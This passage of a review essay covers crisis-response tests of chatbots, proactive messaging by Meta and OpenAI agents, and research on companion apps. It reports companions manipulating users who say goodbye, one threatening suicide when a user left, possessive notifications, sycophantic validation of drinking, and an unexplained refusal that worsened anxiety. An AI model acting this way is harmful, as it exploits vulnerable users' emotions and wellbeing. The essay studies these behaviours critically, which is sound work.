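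That figure overstates the problem, because the missed step was often a specific service or safety measure and the chatbot had usually suggested something else. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. If that holds for the rest, about 2% of recognised crises got no such route. In about 6%, the final reply contained none, though the chatbot had sometimes given one earlier.

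The chatbots' larger weakness was in calming the situation, where the median model met 46% of the requirements, compared with 94.5% for avoiding harmful content. A reply can therefore be kind and harmless but do little for someone who is becoming more agitated. Across the whole checklist, the median model met 71.4% of the requirements and the best met 88.4%. Reference answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist as they wrote.

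The models seemed able to meet the requirements they had missed. When the researchers showed them a reply that met a missed requirement and told them what the requirement was, they could nearly always identify that reply. Without being told, they usually preferred their own. In about 39% of the cases that involved referrals, they argued that leaving out the step had been right. They may sometimes be right, since a person who has just declined a helpline may not want it offered again in the next message. Clinicians would have to decide that case by case.

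Longer replies also scored higher because they had room for more of the checklist items. The top model's replies had a median of 747 words, more than twice the typical length for the other models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. As with LLUMI's long drafts, the reply that scores highest on the checklist could be a poor one for someone in acute distress.

### Whether newer models do better

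Newer chatbots are mostly safer than older ones, at least on the clearest dangers. In the SIM-VAIL audit, newer chatbots scored better except for Grok. Grok 4 had the worst score of the nine models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best. The others were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, all of which newer versions have since superseded.

Transluce's comparison is larger and more recent, covering 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the situation as a practical task and, for example, helped write farewell notes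 to loved ones.

Newer versions don't always score higher, however. In DistressBench, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than Muse Spark 1.2 (84.9% against 88.4%). Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5, but only because it returned fewer empty replies, which count as zero. In the conversations that both answered, Fable 5.1 scored 2.3 points lower.

A company that updates the model behind its agent should therefore repeat its safety tests. It should also test the finished product, because the agent's persona and memory might undo some of the improvement. Transluce checked general chatbots and found that the consumer apps were no safer overall than the bare models, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

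### Glow: why exploring may be riskier than coaching

The people in the Glow test had personal experience of the problems it addresses. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*, worked with 28 clients and six staff of a community health organisation in Los Angeles. Glow is a coach for people at risk from substance use and HIV. It is based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling strong emotions and impulses. One agent asks what led up to a recent episode and what followed. A second agent uses that account to suggest skills and practise them with the user.

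Each participant chose a behaviour they had struggled with, such as using drugs after a rejection. A GPT-based tool suggested risky things to say about it, which the participants worked into their conversations with Glow. Glow handled 27 of 37 such probes well. The coaching agent succeeded with 19 of 21, but the exploring agent with only 8 of 18. The probes for the two agents add up to 39, not 37, so the overall success rate may be 69% rather than the published 73%. Either way, the gap between the agents is too large to be explained by chance.

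One participant asked the exploring agent whether it was reasonable to keep drinking until they finally felt relaxed. It replied that the thought "makes sense when you're feeling anxious". When another said that smoking all day kept them functioning, the agent answered, "That makes total sense". Wang and colleagues call this an empathy trap. The agent validated the drinking along with the anxiety, whereas a trained therapist would accept the anxiety as real without approving of the drinking.

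When a participant asked why they shouldn't continue something that eased their distress, the coaching agent reminded them that they had said earlier that the feelings came back stronger once the numbness wore off. The exploring agent couldn't have done this because it was still collecting the participant's account.

Exploring a person's behaviour may also be riskier than coaching them to change it. Someone who is exploring tries to keep the person talking, avoids judging them and moves on to the next question, and the easiest way to do all that is to agree with whatever they say. A coach is trying to change the behaviour, so a remark that defends it stands out as an obstacle. Journaling agents mostly explore, and many never reach a coaching stage where they might challenge what the user wrote.

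The Glow test can't separate these explanations, because the coaching agent always came second and always had the account. If missing information is the cause, a journaling agent that remembers earlier entries should do better, but memory won't be enough if the cause is the task. Researchers could test this by giving the exploring agent an account from a previous session and repeating the probes. Meanwhile, designers could have the agent ask about consequences with open questions that don't express approval, such as "How did you feel the next morning?"

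The results are preliminary. One researcher, supervised by a clinician, judged the replies without standard criteria, and the participants knew they were trying to provoke mistakes. The paper doesn't name the model versions. The team also excluded people at active risk of suicide, so the failures involve encouraging harmful habits in everyday conversations, not responding to emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies, but a journaling agent will encounter far more people with everyday problems, such as drinking on a bad day.

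### A first message sent into a crisis

None of the tests described here covers an agent that writes first. In the SIM-VAIL audit, every turn begins with a message from the user, and the chatbot has no information about them from previous days. DistressBench also starts with the user describing their distress. Both therefore test whether a chatbot can respond to a crisis that is already evident in the user's messages. The median model in DistressBench met 82.5% of the requirements for recognising a crisis, but an agent about to send a check-in does not yet have a user message to assess.

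Suppose a user said on Monday that their mother was having an operation on Thursday. On Thursday evening, the agent writes, "Your mum's operation was today! How did it go?" This message is thoughtful if she is recovering well but terrible if she died that afternoon, and the agent has the same information either way. It would be safer to assume less: "You mentioned your mum's operation was today. If you'd like to write about it, you can do that here." Even this would remind a grieving person of the worst part of their day, at a moment they didn't choose.

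The timing of a check-in also affects when people disclose a crisis. An agent that asks "How are you feeling?" at 11 pm will get some of its most serious answers then, when a clinic is closed and friends may be asleep. The MindfulDiary and Therabot studies had staff who could step in, and Flourish's staff reviewed flagged conversations. If no staff are on duty, an agent can offer only its own reply and a helpline number.

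One model in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in about a third of the conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated, but in under 1% of those about planning suicide. Getting no reply is bad when someone has opened a chatbot themselves, and it would be worse if the agent had first asked them how they were.

There is also a case for sending the message, because people in crisis may not open the app themselves. If they replied, most current models would suggest some form of human help, judging by DistressBench. Whether to send it depends on how many people a check-in reaches who would otherwise have told nobody, and how many it hurts. Simulations can't measure either.

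Tests with simulated users could catch the worst opening messages. Researchers could give an agent the same past conversation about a mother's upcoming operation many times and vary what has happened since: the mother recovered, she died, the operation was postponed, or the user is now suicidal for an unrelated reason. Without knowing which had happened, the agent would decide whether to write, when, and what to say. The simulated user would then respond according to their situation or not respond at all. Clinicians would judge each opening message against all the situations, not only the most likely one.

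The scoring would have to change too. DistressBench scores an empty reply as zero, which is right when someone has asked for help, but staying silent can be the best choice for an agent that nobody has written to. Simulations would have an advantage over field studies such as ComPeer's because researchers would know why a simulated user didn't answer, having written the reason into the prompt.

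## Commercial products that message users first: audits and company records

Companies that sell agents need people to keep using them, and a cheap way to bring someone back is to have the agent send a message, called a re-engagement message. "How did your interview go?" can be a kind question, a re-engagement message or both. To judge which, an outsider has to look at the rules behind the message, what the company gains from a reply, and how the agent behaves when the user wants to stop.

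### Meta's Project Omni

The most detailed public record of such rules is a set of leaked training documents for Project Omni, Meta's work on chatbots that send follow-up messages on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Business Insider reported on the documents in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). The chatbots were characters that people create with Meta's AI Studio. Freelancers at Alignerr, a data-labelling company, simulated the messages and checked that they were relevant, friendly and within the rules.

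The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* describes those rules. A bot could write first only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up, and if the user didn't answer, it had to stop. It also had to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had brought them up. In one example, a film bot called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has found any new soundtracks and offers ideas for a movie night.

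Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the project's stated purpose from the guidelines, which was to "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

The five-message threshold measures how much someone uses a bot, which is a poor guide to whether they would welcome a message from it. A person who can't sleep after a breakup and sends the bot five messages at 2 am meets the threshold, as does a film fan who sends five. Because the person raised the breakup, the rule on emotional topics would also let the bot bring it up again.

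Meta's stopping rule is stricter than ComPeer's, which paused for only three hours after an unanswered message. ComPeer's designers wanted to support stressed students, while Meta's guidelines mention retention, so a considerate rule can come with a commercial aim. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Meta's limit applies to each bot separately. If it does, the rule is less considerate, because someone who chats with six characters could get six follow-ups.

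A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that the bots would message only people who had started a conversation, and would stop if those people didn't reply. Meta declined to say which features were already public. Some were apparently in early testing and others in internal trials. It is unclear whether Meta ever released the follow-up messages widely.

### Personal agents that act without being asked

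The largest companies have since built proactive contact into general assistants. In September 2025, OpenAI released a preview of Pulse, a feature that does research on its own and delivers updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that waiting for questions "always puts the burden on you for the next step". Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) points out that such a feature could encourage people to hand over more private data.

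Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people aged 18 and over. It runs in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) compares chatting with it to messaging another person. Muse makes unprompted suggestions and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). One of Meta's promotional images shows the message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?"

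OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, always-on agents that it presents as colourful, fuzzy characters that users name themselves. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never*). A dot can watch ongoing work, suggest or complete the next step, and ask for approval before sensitive actions. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples, such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper.

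These are practical reasons to message someone, and the agent doesn't ask how anyone feels in any of OpenAI's everyday examples. But an agent that reads email and calendars will also come across funerals and cancelled therapy appointments, and the examples don't show whether it would mention them.

People will probably also tell these agents about their private lives, whatever the agents are for. Contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said many users shared highly personal details, along with real names and phone numbers (Fortune, 2025).

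Both companies emphasise that the user stays in control. Meta lets users decide how much access Muse gets, and a separate system called Sentinel allows low-risk tasks but asks before doing anything consequential. This is a sensible way to prevent a wrong purchase, but a message asking about someone's mother would presumably count as low-risk too, even though it could matter more than a wrong purchase to a person whose mother has just died.

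The makers of well-being apps such as Flourish and Woebot have described their reminders in published trials. Less public evidence exists about how often the big companion apps message users first, or what triggers those messages. Researchers have looked more closely at what these apps do when someone tries to leave.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye before leaving in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish. The share rose with conversation length, to more than half in some of the longest. A company therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

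The team audited six apps to find out how they respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of casual messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Sources of revenue at the time |
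|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Ads and premium add-ons |
| Talkie | 57% | Ads and premium add-ons |
| Replika | 31% | Premium add-ons |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | Premium add-ons |
| Chai | 13.5% | Ads and premium add-ons |
| Flourish | 0% | No ads or premium add-ons |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the companion would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the companion acted as if it could stop the user from leaving, for instance by grabbing their arm. The rest ignored the goodbye. Some replies fell into more than one group.

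The audit shows that these replies are common, but not that the companies intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character built for romantic drama might grab someone's arm because that is typical of the genre. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from the developers' prompts or from how companies train and optimise the models. A company that knows about the replies and leaves them in place still benefits from them.

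The business models don't explain the pattern well either. Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five, well below Replika, which had no ads. Flourish fits the idea that an app designed for well-being behaves better, but it is only one app. De Freitas also has a financial interest in Flourish's maker. Two of the audit's three authors judged the replies, and they agreed almost perfectly, but someone without a stake in the company should still repeat the comparison.

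### Whether the tactics work

The team then tested the tactics on people. In the first experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five replies taken from the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent, average | Extra time, average |
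|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care…" | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?…" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?…" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "…before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

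The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×", is based on the messages people sent after the last of these replies. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got a normal goodbye sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic kept people for about a minute and a half longer.

Part of that effect may have little to do with emotion. The friendly goodbye closed the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test a reply that kept the conversation open without pressure, such as "Bye! Should I save that recipe for you?", so the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of asking a question.

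There is better evidence that people weren't staying for pleasure. Enjoyment ratings didn't explain the extra messages, though curiosity did for the "one more thing" reply. With every tactic, anger explained some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to object. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself. People seem to be polite to a chatbot even when it ignores them.

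In a later paper, De Freitas suggests that such tactics also work because a companion that seems hurt makes users want to look after it, so leaving means abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a source of comfort. The experiment offers little support for this. Guilt didn't explain any of the extra chatting, and the plea "I exist solely for you" had the smallest effect of the five. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts that the effect grows with attachment. A second experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. That doesn't test the prediction, because the reply relies on curiosity and neither conversation was long enough for people to become attached. Interviews with long-term users are a better source of evidence on guilt about leaving.

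In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, 70 when it begged, 46 for a neutral goodbye, and 43 for the "one more thing" reply. People rated that last reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't seem to hold it against the company. Complaints and cancellations may therefore discourage companies from sending clingy messages, but they provide little reason to drop "one more thing", the tactic that prolonged chats most.

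### Why a goodbye and a first message raise the same question

When a product messages users after they say goodbye or without being asked, they have decided to stop talking, have already stopped, or have not yet started. They haven't requested anything, so the company must have some other reason to write. It could be concern for the user or a wish to prolong a session that earns the company money.

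Neither kind of message is suspicious in itself. If someone has spent the evening writing that they want to die and then types "bye", the agent should ask whether they are safe. The simulated users in the audit only made small talk, so that situation never arose.

The "one more thing" tactic would be easy to use in a notification. "There's something I've been meaning to tell you" withholds information in the same way, so the user has to open the app to get it. These experiments didn't test notifications, so the tactic's effect there is a guess. Politeness probably also leads people to respond to notifications, particularly people who worry about letting others down. Feng and colleagues noted that dismissing a companion's message can feel like rejecting someone.

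### What the companies gain

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which depend on people coming back. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives and training for engagement as possible causes of harmful behaviour. It cites XiaoIce, a Chinese companion that its developers explicitly optimised for an engagement measure. The paper presents hypotheses without testing them. One of its concerns is that a relationship with a companion has no natural end, which also means there is no obvious point at which an agent should stop messaging the user.

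A company that sells ads gains from each extra minute of use, whereas one that charges a flat monthly fee mainly wants the customer not to cancel, and long conversations cost it money. When Ortiz (2026) asked in *Dots opens up* why OpenAI had limited the first release of Dots, chief executive Sam Altman answered that the feature needs a lot of computing power. A subscription company has less reason to make an agent chatty, though it might still want a message to arrive just before the subscription renews.

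Meta's record shows how chats can also become valuable as data. Court documents from before the Omni leak show that Meta expected its generative AI products to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, and perhaps as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. In October 2025, it announced that from December 16 it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts people see. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that people could opt out only by not using the assistant.

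Under that policy, Meta can make money from the answer to a chatbot's friendly question by using it to target ads. For example, if Meta AI asked how someone's week had gone and they said they were moving in with their partner, Meta could show them furniture ads. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the next concern is whether chatbots will start nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target. Bender was making a prediction and offered no evidence that Meta does this. Meta answered that it was focused on "building a great consumer experience" and that ads would not appear inside the conversations. It also described the change as a natural progression that many users had assumed was already in place.

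Meta promises that Muse has no advertising and that it keeps users' conversations away from its ad systems. The Next Web notes that this is a policy Meta could revoke. Meta planned a confidential version for later in 2026, in which it wouldn't be able to see what happens in a user's workspace. That would protect users more strongly because it wouldn't depend on Meta keeping its promise.

### The companies' case

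In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo makes OpenAI's case for proactive agents by comparing them to the human assistants of wealthy people, who know their employers' preferences and anticipate their needs. This case doesn't depend on engagement. Someone who is overwhelmed may not know what to ask for, so a good suggestion could help them more than a perfect answer.

The comparison with a human assistant leaves out who sets the goals. Someone who employs an assistant would soon object if the assistant kept finding reasons to chat. But an agent's targets are set by the company that runs it, and the user can influence them only indirectly.

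Companies can also reply that people who don't want the messages can limit them or turn them off. OpenAI, for example, lets users tell Pulse which updates are useful. Many people do keep notifications off, including most of those who had the JOOL app. But someone who turns everything off also loses the reminder about Thursday's interview, and some of the people harmed by frequent messages may want them most. Knox and colleagues distinguish between giving people what they want now and respecting what they want for themselves, as with a smoker who asks for a cigarette but hopes to quit. An off switch doesn't resolve that conflict for a lonely person who looks forward to a companion's nightly message but also wishes they spent their evenings with friends.

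### Telling a check-in from a re-engagement message

Outsiders can use test accounts to observe a company's messages, though not its motives, as the farewell audit did. That audit took only a few minutes of conversation per account, but testing first messages would mean leaving accounts idle for weeks and recording every notification.

Auditors can test fairly easily what triggers a message. Two testers could have the same conversation with the product, except that one mentions an interview on Thursday, and then both stop writing. If only that tester gets a message, on Thursday, then an event in the user's life triggered it. If both get one on the third day of silence, their absence triggered it. Absence can be a reason for concern, so a third tester should tell the product beforehand that they will be on holiday for a week. If it still sends them a message asking where they have been, that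 message is hard to explain as concern.

The tester should then leave the messages unanswered and see whether they stop. If they continue or become more emotional, they look like attempts to re-engage the user. Stopping doesn't prove good intentions. Project Omni's bots had to stop after one unanswered message, but users qualified for that message by having used the bot, and one stated aim was retention.

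It also matters whether the message is useful to someone who doesn't open the app. "Good luck at three" is complete on its own, like the caring letters Motto sent to former patients, but users have to tap on "I've had a thought about your interview" to get anything from it.

It is hardest for outsiders to tell whether a company chooses between messages by how many replies they get or by how users feel afterwards. Only the company's own records would settle this, and outsiders saw Omni's only because of a leak. A company that wanted outsiders to believe its messages were check-ins could publish the measure it uses and its test results.

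Finally, a tester can check whether the agent supports the user's other relationships. The test user could mention a sister they get on well with and later report a lonely weekend. A supportive agent might suggest calling her. The user could answer the next check-in with "I'm at my sister's tonight, talk another time." If the agent wishes them a nice evening, it passes this test. If it replies that it was looking forward to their chat, it is using the same kind of pressure that the audit found when users said goodbye. The tester could then use the same account to report several good weeks in a row and see whether the agent messages less often as the user needs it less.

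## Users' own accounts: surveys, interviews and reported deaths

Users can describe how a companion's message feels and what they do next, while an audit can record only what the companion sends. Users' accounts also include people whom many trials excluded, such as those with suicidal thoughts. But nearly all the users who gave accounts chose to speak, so how researchers found them matters a lot.

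### What people liked about ChatGPT

In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed discussion on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to December 2023. They searched for 118 words such as "therapist", "lonely" and "grief", then removed duplicates and anything that wasn't about discussing mental health with ChatGPT. This left 177 posts and 9,924 comments.

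Users liked that ChatGPT was always available, didn't judge them and never got tired of listening. Some lived far from their friends, had parents who dismissed their problems, or faced months on a waiting list for therapy. One user preferred a machine after a frustrating therapy session because they couldn't think about anyone else's feelings just then.

Some people used ChatGPT as a journal. One typed out the day's worries in a single paragraph before bed, and ChatGPT picked out what seemed important. Others used it to plan what to tell their therapist or to write difficult messages. It helped one user write to a parent they had been avoiding and get back in touch.

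Much of what these users valued depends on the user starting the conversation. Someone who is exhausted doesn't have to do anything for an agent that stays silent until needed. An agent that sends check-ins would be a little more like the friends whose feelings these users didn't want to manage, especially if it seemed hurt when they didn't answer.

Privacy concerns also affected what users shared. One user held back in therapy because they feared the therapist would judge or report them, but told ChatGPT everything. Others worried about the company reading their chats, and some disguised their problems as a story about someone with a made-up name.

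Users also saw risks in how readily ChatGPT agreed with them. One pointed out that people can use it to back up their negative beliefs. Another said their most helpful therapy sessions had been exhausting, and suspected that ChatGPT was only telling them what they wanted to hear.

The study shows what some people got from ChatGPT, but not how common those experiences were. Someone who tried it once and found it useless has little reason to join a forum about it. The posts also date from ChatGPT's first year, so they describe much older models.

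### People with a bad experience to report

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 people about bad psychological experiences with chatbots. Nearly all were recruited through a product-testing site that screened for adults in the United States who had lived with mental health problems and had such an experience. From 290 incidents, the researchers built a taxonomy of 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 harms and 15 features of the user's situation. They then discussed the taxonomy in three workshops with seven people who represent others with mental health conditions.

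Some of the harms developed slowly. One participant felt that the chatbot was the only place they were heard, and noticed they were becoming attached to the conversations. Another said it gave them "a false sense of friendship" and let them withdraw.

Others came from a single reply. One person asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot refused without properly explaining why, which made the anxiety worse. An agent can therefore cause harm by refusing to discuss distress, and a refusal would probably hurt more if the agent had first asked how the person was feeling. The workshop participants wanted chatbots to ask questions before offering solutions, and the experts in Singapore wanted the same from human peer supporters.

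About half of the incidents interfered with daily life. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28% of cases and up to a year or more in 8%. Only people who had had a bad experience could take part, so these figures show that a conversation with a chatbot can have lasting effects, but not how often this happens.

None of the 19 behaviours involves a chatbot contacting the user first. That isn't surprising, since 70% of the incidents involved ChatGPT and the survey ended in September 2024, a year before OpenAI released Pulse. The closest match is a harm Chandra and colleagues call perceived intrusion. One participant felt watched because a chatbot had used personal information despite their privacy settings. A check-in about something the user had forgotten mentioning might feel similar.

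### Companions that wouldn't let go

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

Participants said their companions kept coaxing them to continue talking. When one man told his companion that talking had lifted his low mood, it asked him to describe how he felt now. Another man's companion told him as he left for school that it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone. This reverses the usual check-in, because the user has to remember to report back.

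One woman's AI companion became possessive, and when she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person but was frightened anyway, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another participant wanted to leave a platform but went back because the companions seemed so lifelike.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their interviews fit the results of the farewell audit but, like the audit, can't show what the designers intended. The companion that made the threat, for example, was a user-created character based on someone in a book who had a mental illness.

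Two of the 16 described proactive contact. One woman's companion messaged her from time to time. She suspected that the platform was partly trying to get her to chat, but she also felt that the companion might need company, since it could only feel "alive" while they were talking.

The other woman used Character.AI and also had a human boyfriend. When she went to his city, her AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One said, "I could be better." She disliked the messages but was still in the relationship with the companion when Chen and Hiniker interviewed her. She didn't share any chats, so this account relies on her memory, and it doesn't include what triggered the notifications. If it is accurate, the messages were worse than the frequent ones that annoyed ComPeer's users, because they competed directly with a human relationship.

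Unprompted attention could also be welcome. A third woman's companion would suddenly bring up small details she had mentioned days before, which she took as a sign that he cared. This happened when they were already chatting, but a check-in uses the same kind of memory.

With only 16 participants, some recruited because they had posted publicly about their companions, the study can't show how common any of this is.

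### Loneliness, dependence and the direction of cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, calls the evidence on AI companions mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The results seem to vary with the user, the design and the pattern of use.

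The report also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The report's other figures imply roughly 700 million weekly users, which would make that about a million people. The estimate would leave out anyone who depends on the chatbot without showing it in what they type.

Heavy use of companions is linked with loneliness, but this doesn't prove that companions make people lonely. Lonely people may seek them out, and an event such as moving to a new city could cause both the loneliness and the chatting. De Freitas cites a study of students using chatbots in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, but that gap could have existed before any of them opened the app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier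 use.

Both directions could be true for the same person, who might chat because they're lonely and then turn down an invitation because chatting is easier. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites studies in which companions eased loneliness in the moment, and others in which heavy, dependent use displaced human contact, particularly for people who already had little support.

Following people over time can help separate these explanations. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Heavier use in the second survey was associated with less time spent with people in person and lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start.

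This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't settle the question. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. If someone became depressed in the tenth month, stopped going out and started chatting more, the data would look the same as if the chatting had come first. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The link through continued use was tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of earlier use. Nearly two-thirds of participants didn't complete the second survey, and their experience may have been different.

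Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In the three-week Replika trial, loneliness did not differ significantly between people who chatted and people who played word games. Chen and Hiniker cite another randomised trial, in which a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. The two trials suggest that a companion can displace human relationships, but not that this usually happens.

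If heavy use itself causes harm, an agent that contacts users first could harm them just by increasing use, even if its messages are kind.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Some users come to rely on an agent that the company then changes or shuts down. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events from February 2023 to May 2026. The companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which some people regarded as a friend. The list also includes Woebot.

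For 19 of the events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about the platforms, written between 90 days before each change and 14 days after it. They used older text classifiers to label each one for signs of distress. To account for wider trends, they also included posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa in the statistical model.

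| Type of expression | Rise in odds when the change began | Extra rise if users lost something the relationship relied on | Extra rise if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear effect |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear effect |
| Loneliness | No clear effect | 35.2% | 49.2% |
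| Depression | No clear effect | 9.7% | 7.7% |

These figures are relative, so if 2% of posts had contained suicidal expression before a change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The 95% interval for the change in odds runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Practical help included letting people export their conversations or keep using an older model for a while.

The figures are not a reliable measure of harm to individuals. Upset users may be more likely than contented ones to post on the forum after a change, so the average post could become more distressed without anyone feeling worse. A classifier might also mistake a post about a companion "dying" for a suicidal one. And except where users had lost access completely, Do and colleagues included only changes with a documented negative reaction, which made them more likely to find distress.

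Still, the study gives designers a reason to be careful about stopping contact. If an agent has asked someone about their day every evening for six months and then goes silent because the company has changed its prices, the user may not know whether the cause is a fault, a company decision or something they did. Do and colleagues didn't study the loss of check-ins alone, which would probably matter less than losing the whole companion. But a company could, with little effort, explain the change beforehand and let people keep their conversations. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss, especially among people who were more attached.

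Stopping can hurt users even when it is the safer choice. Safety or legal concerns prompted 15 of the 30 changes. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, and later research found that losing access was very distressing for some. A company faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it decides that a user has become too dependent on its messages.

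### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells her story through her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, and a nearly 1,800-page log of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT.

Rottenberg moved in with her parents in autumn 2024 when her mental health got worse, and they helped her find a therapist and doctors. She told ChatGPT how serious things were, but not her parents, her best friend or her therapist. She had instructed the chatbot to act as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt shared on Reddit. She mostly used it for ordinary things, such as recipes and job applications.

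When Rottenberg wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a list of steps, suggesting professional help, a safety plan and the US crisis line, 988. It is unclear whether she contacted the line. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as so many bullet points. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for the story, said the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. The chatbot also didn't explore why she was unwilling to tell her therapist.

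ChatGPT did not alert anyone. RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* reports that her family learned of the conversations about six months after her death, when her best friend looked through her laptop.

### Reach out, raise the alarm, or don't confide at all

One response to her death is to argue that such agents should do more than wait. The people around her were already trying to help, and the chatbot had information that could have led them to act. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told MPR News that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person, and suggested that such a person could join the conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature that can notify someone the user has chosen.

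This case supports alerting other people much more strongly than it supports sending the user more messages. Rottenberg was already writing to ChatGPT regularly, so a check-in from "Harry" the next morning would have added another conversation with the only confidant she had told. Check-ins might do more for someone who has told an agent about suicidal thoughts once and then stopped writing.

Reiley, by contrast, believes that if her daughter hadn't been able to confide in the chatbot, her friend, therapist or parents would have learned more about her distress, and "she might be alive today". On this view, confiding in the chatbot was itself harmful because it let Rottenberg express her despair where nobody would see it. An agent that sent warm messages every day might make this harm worse.

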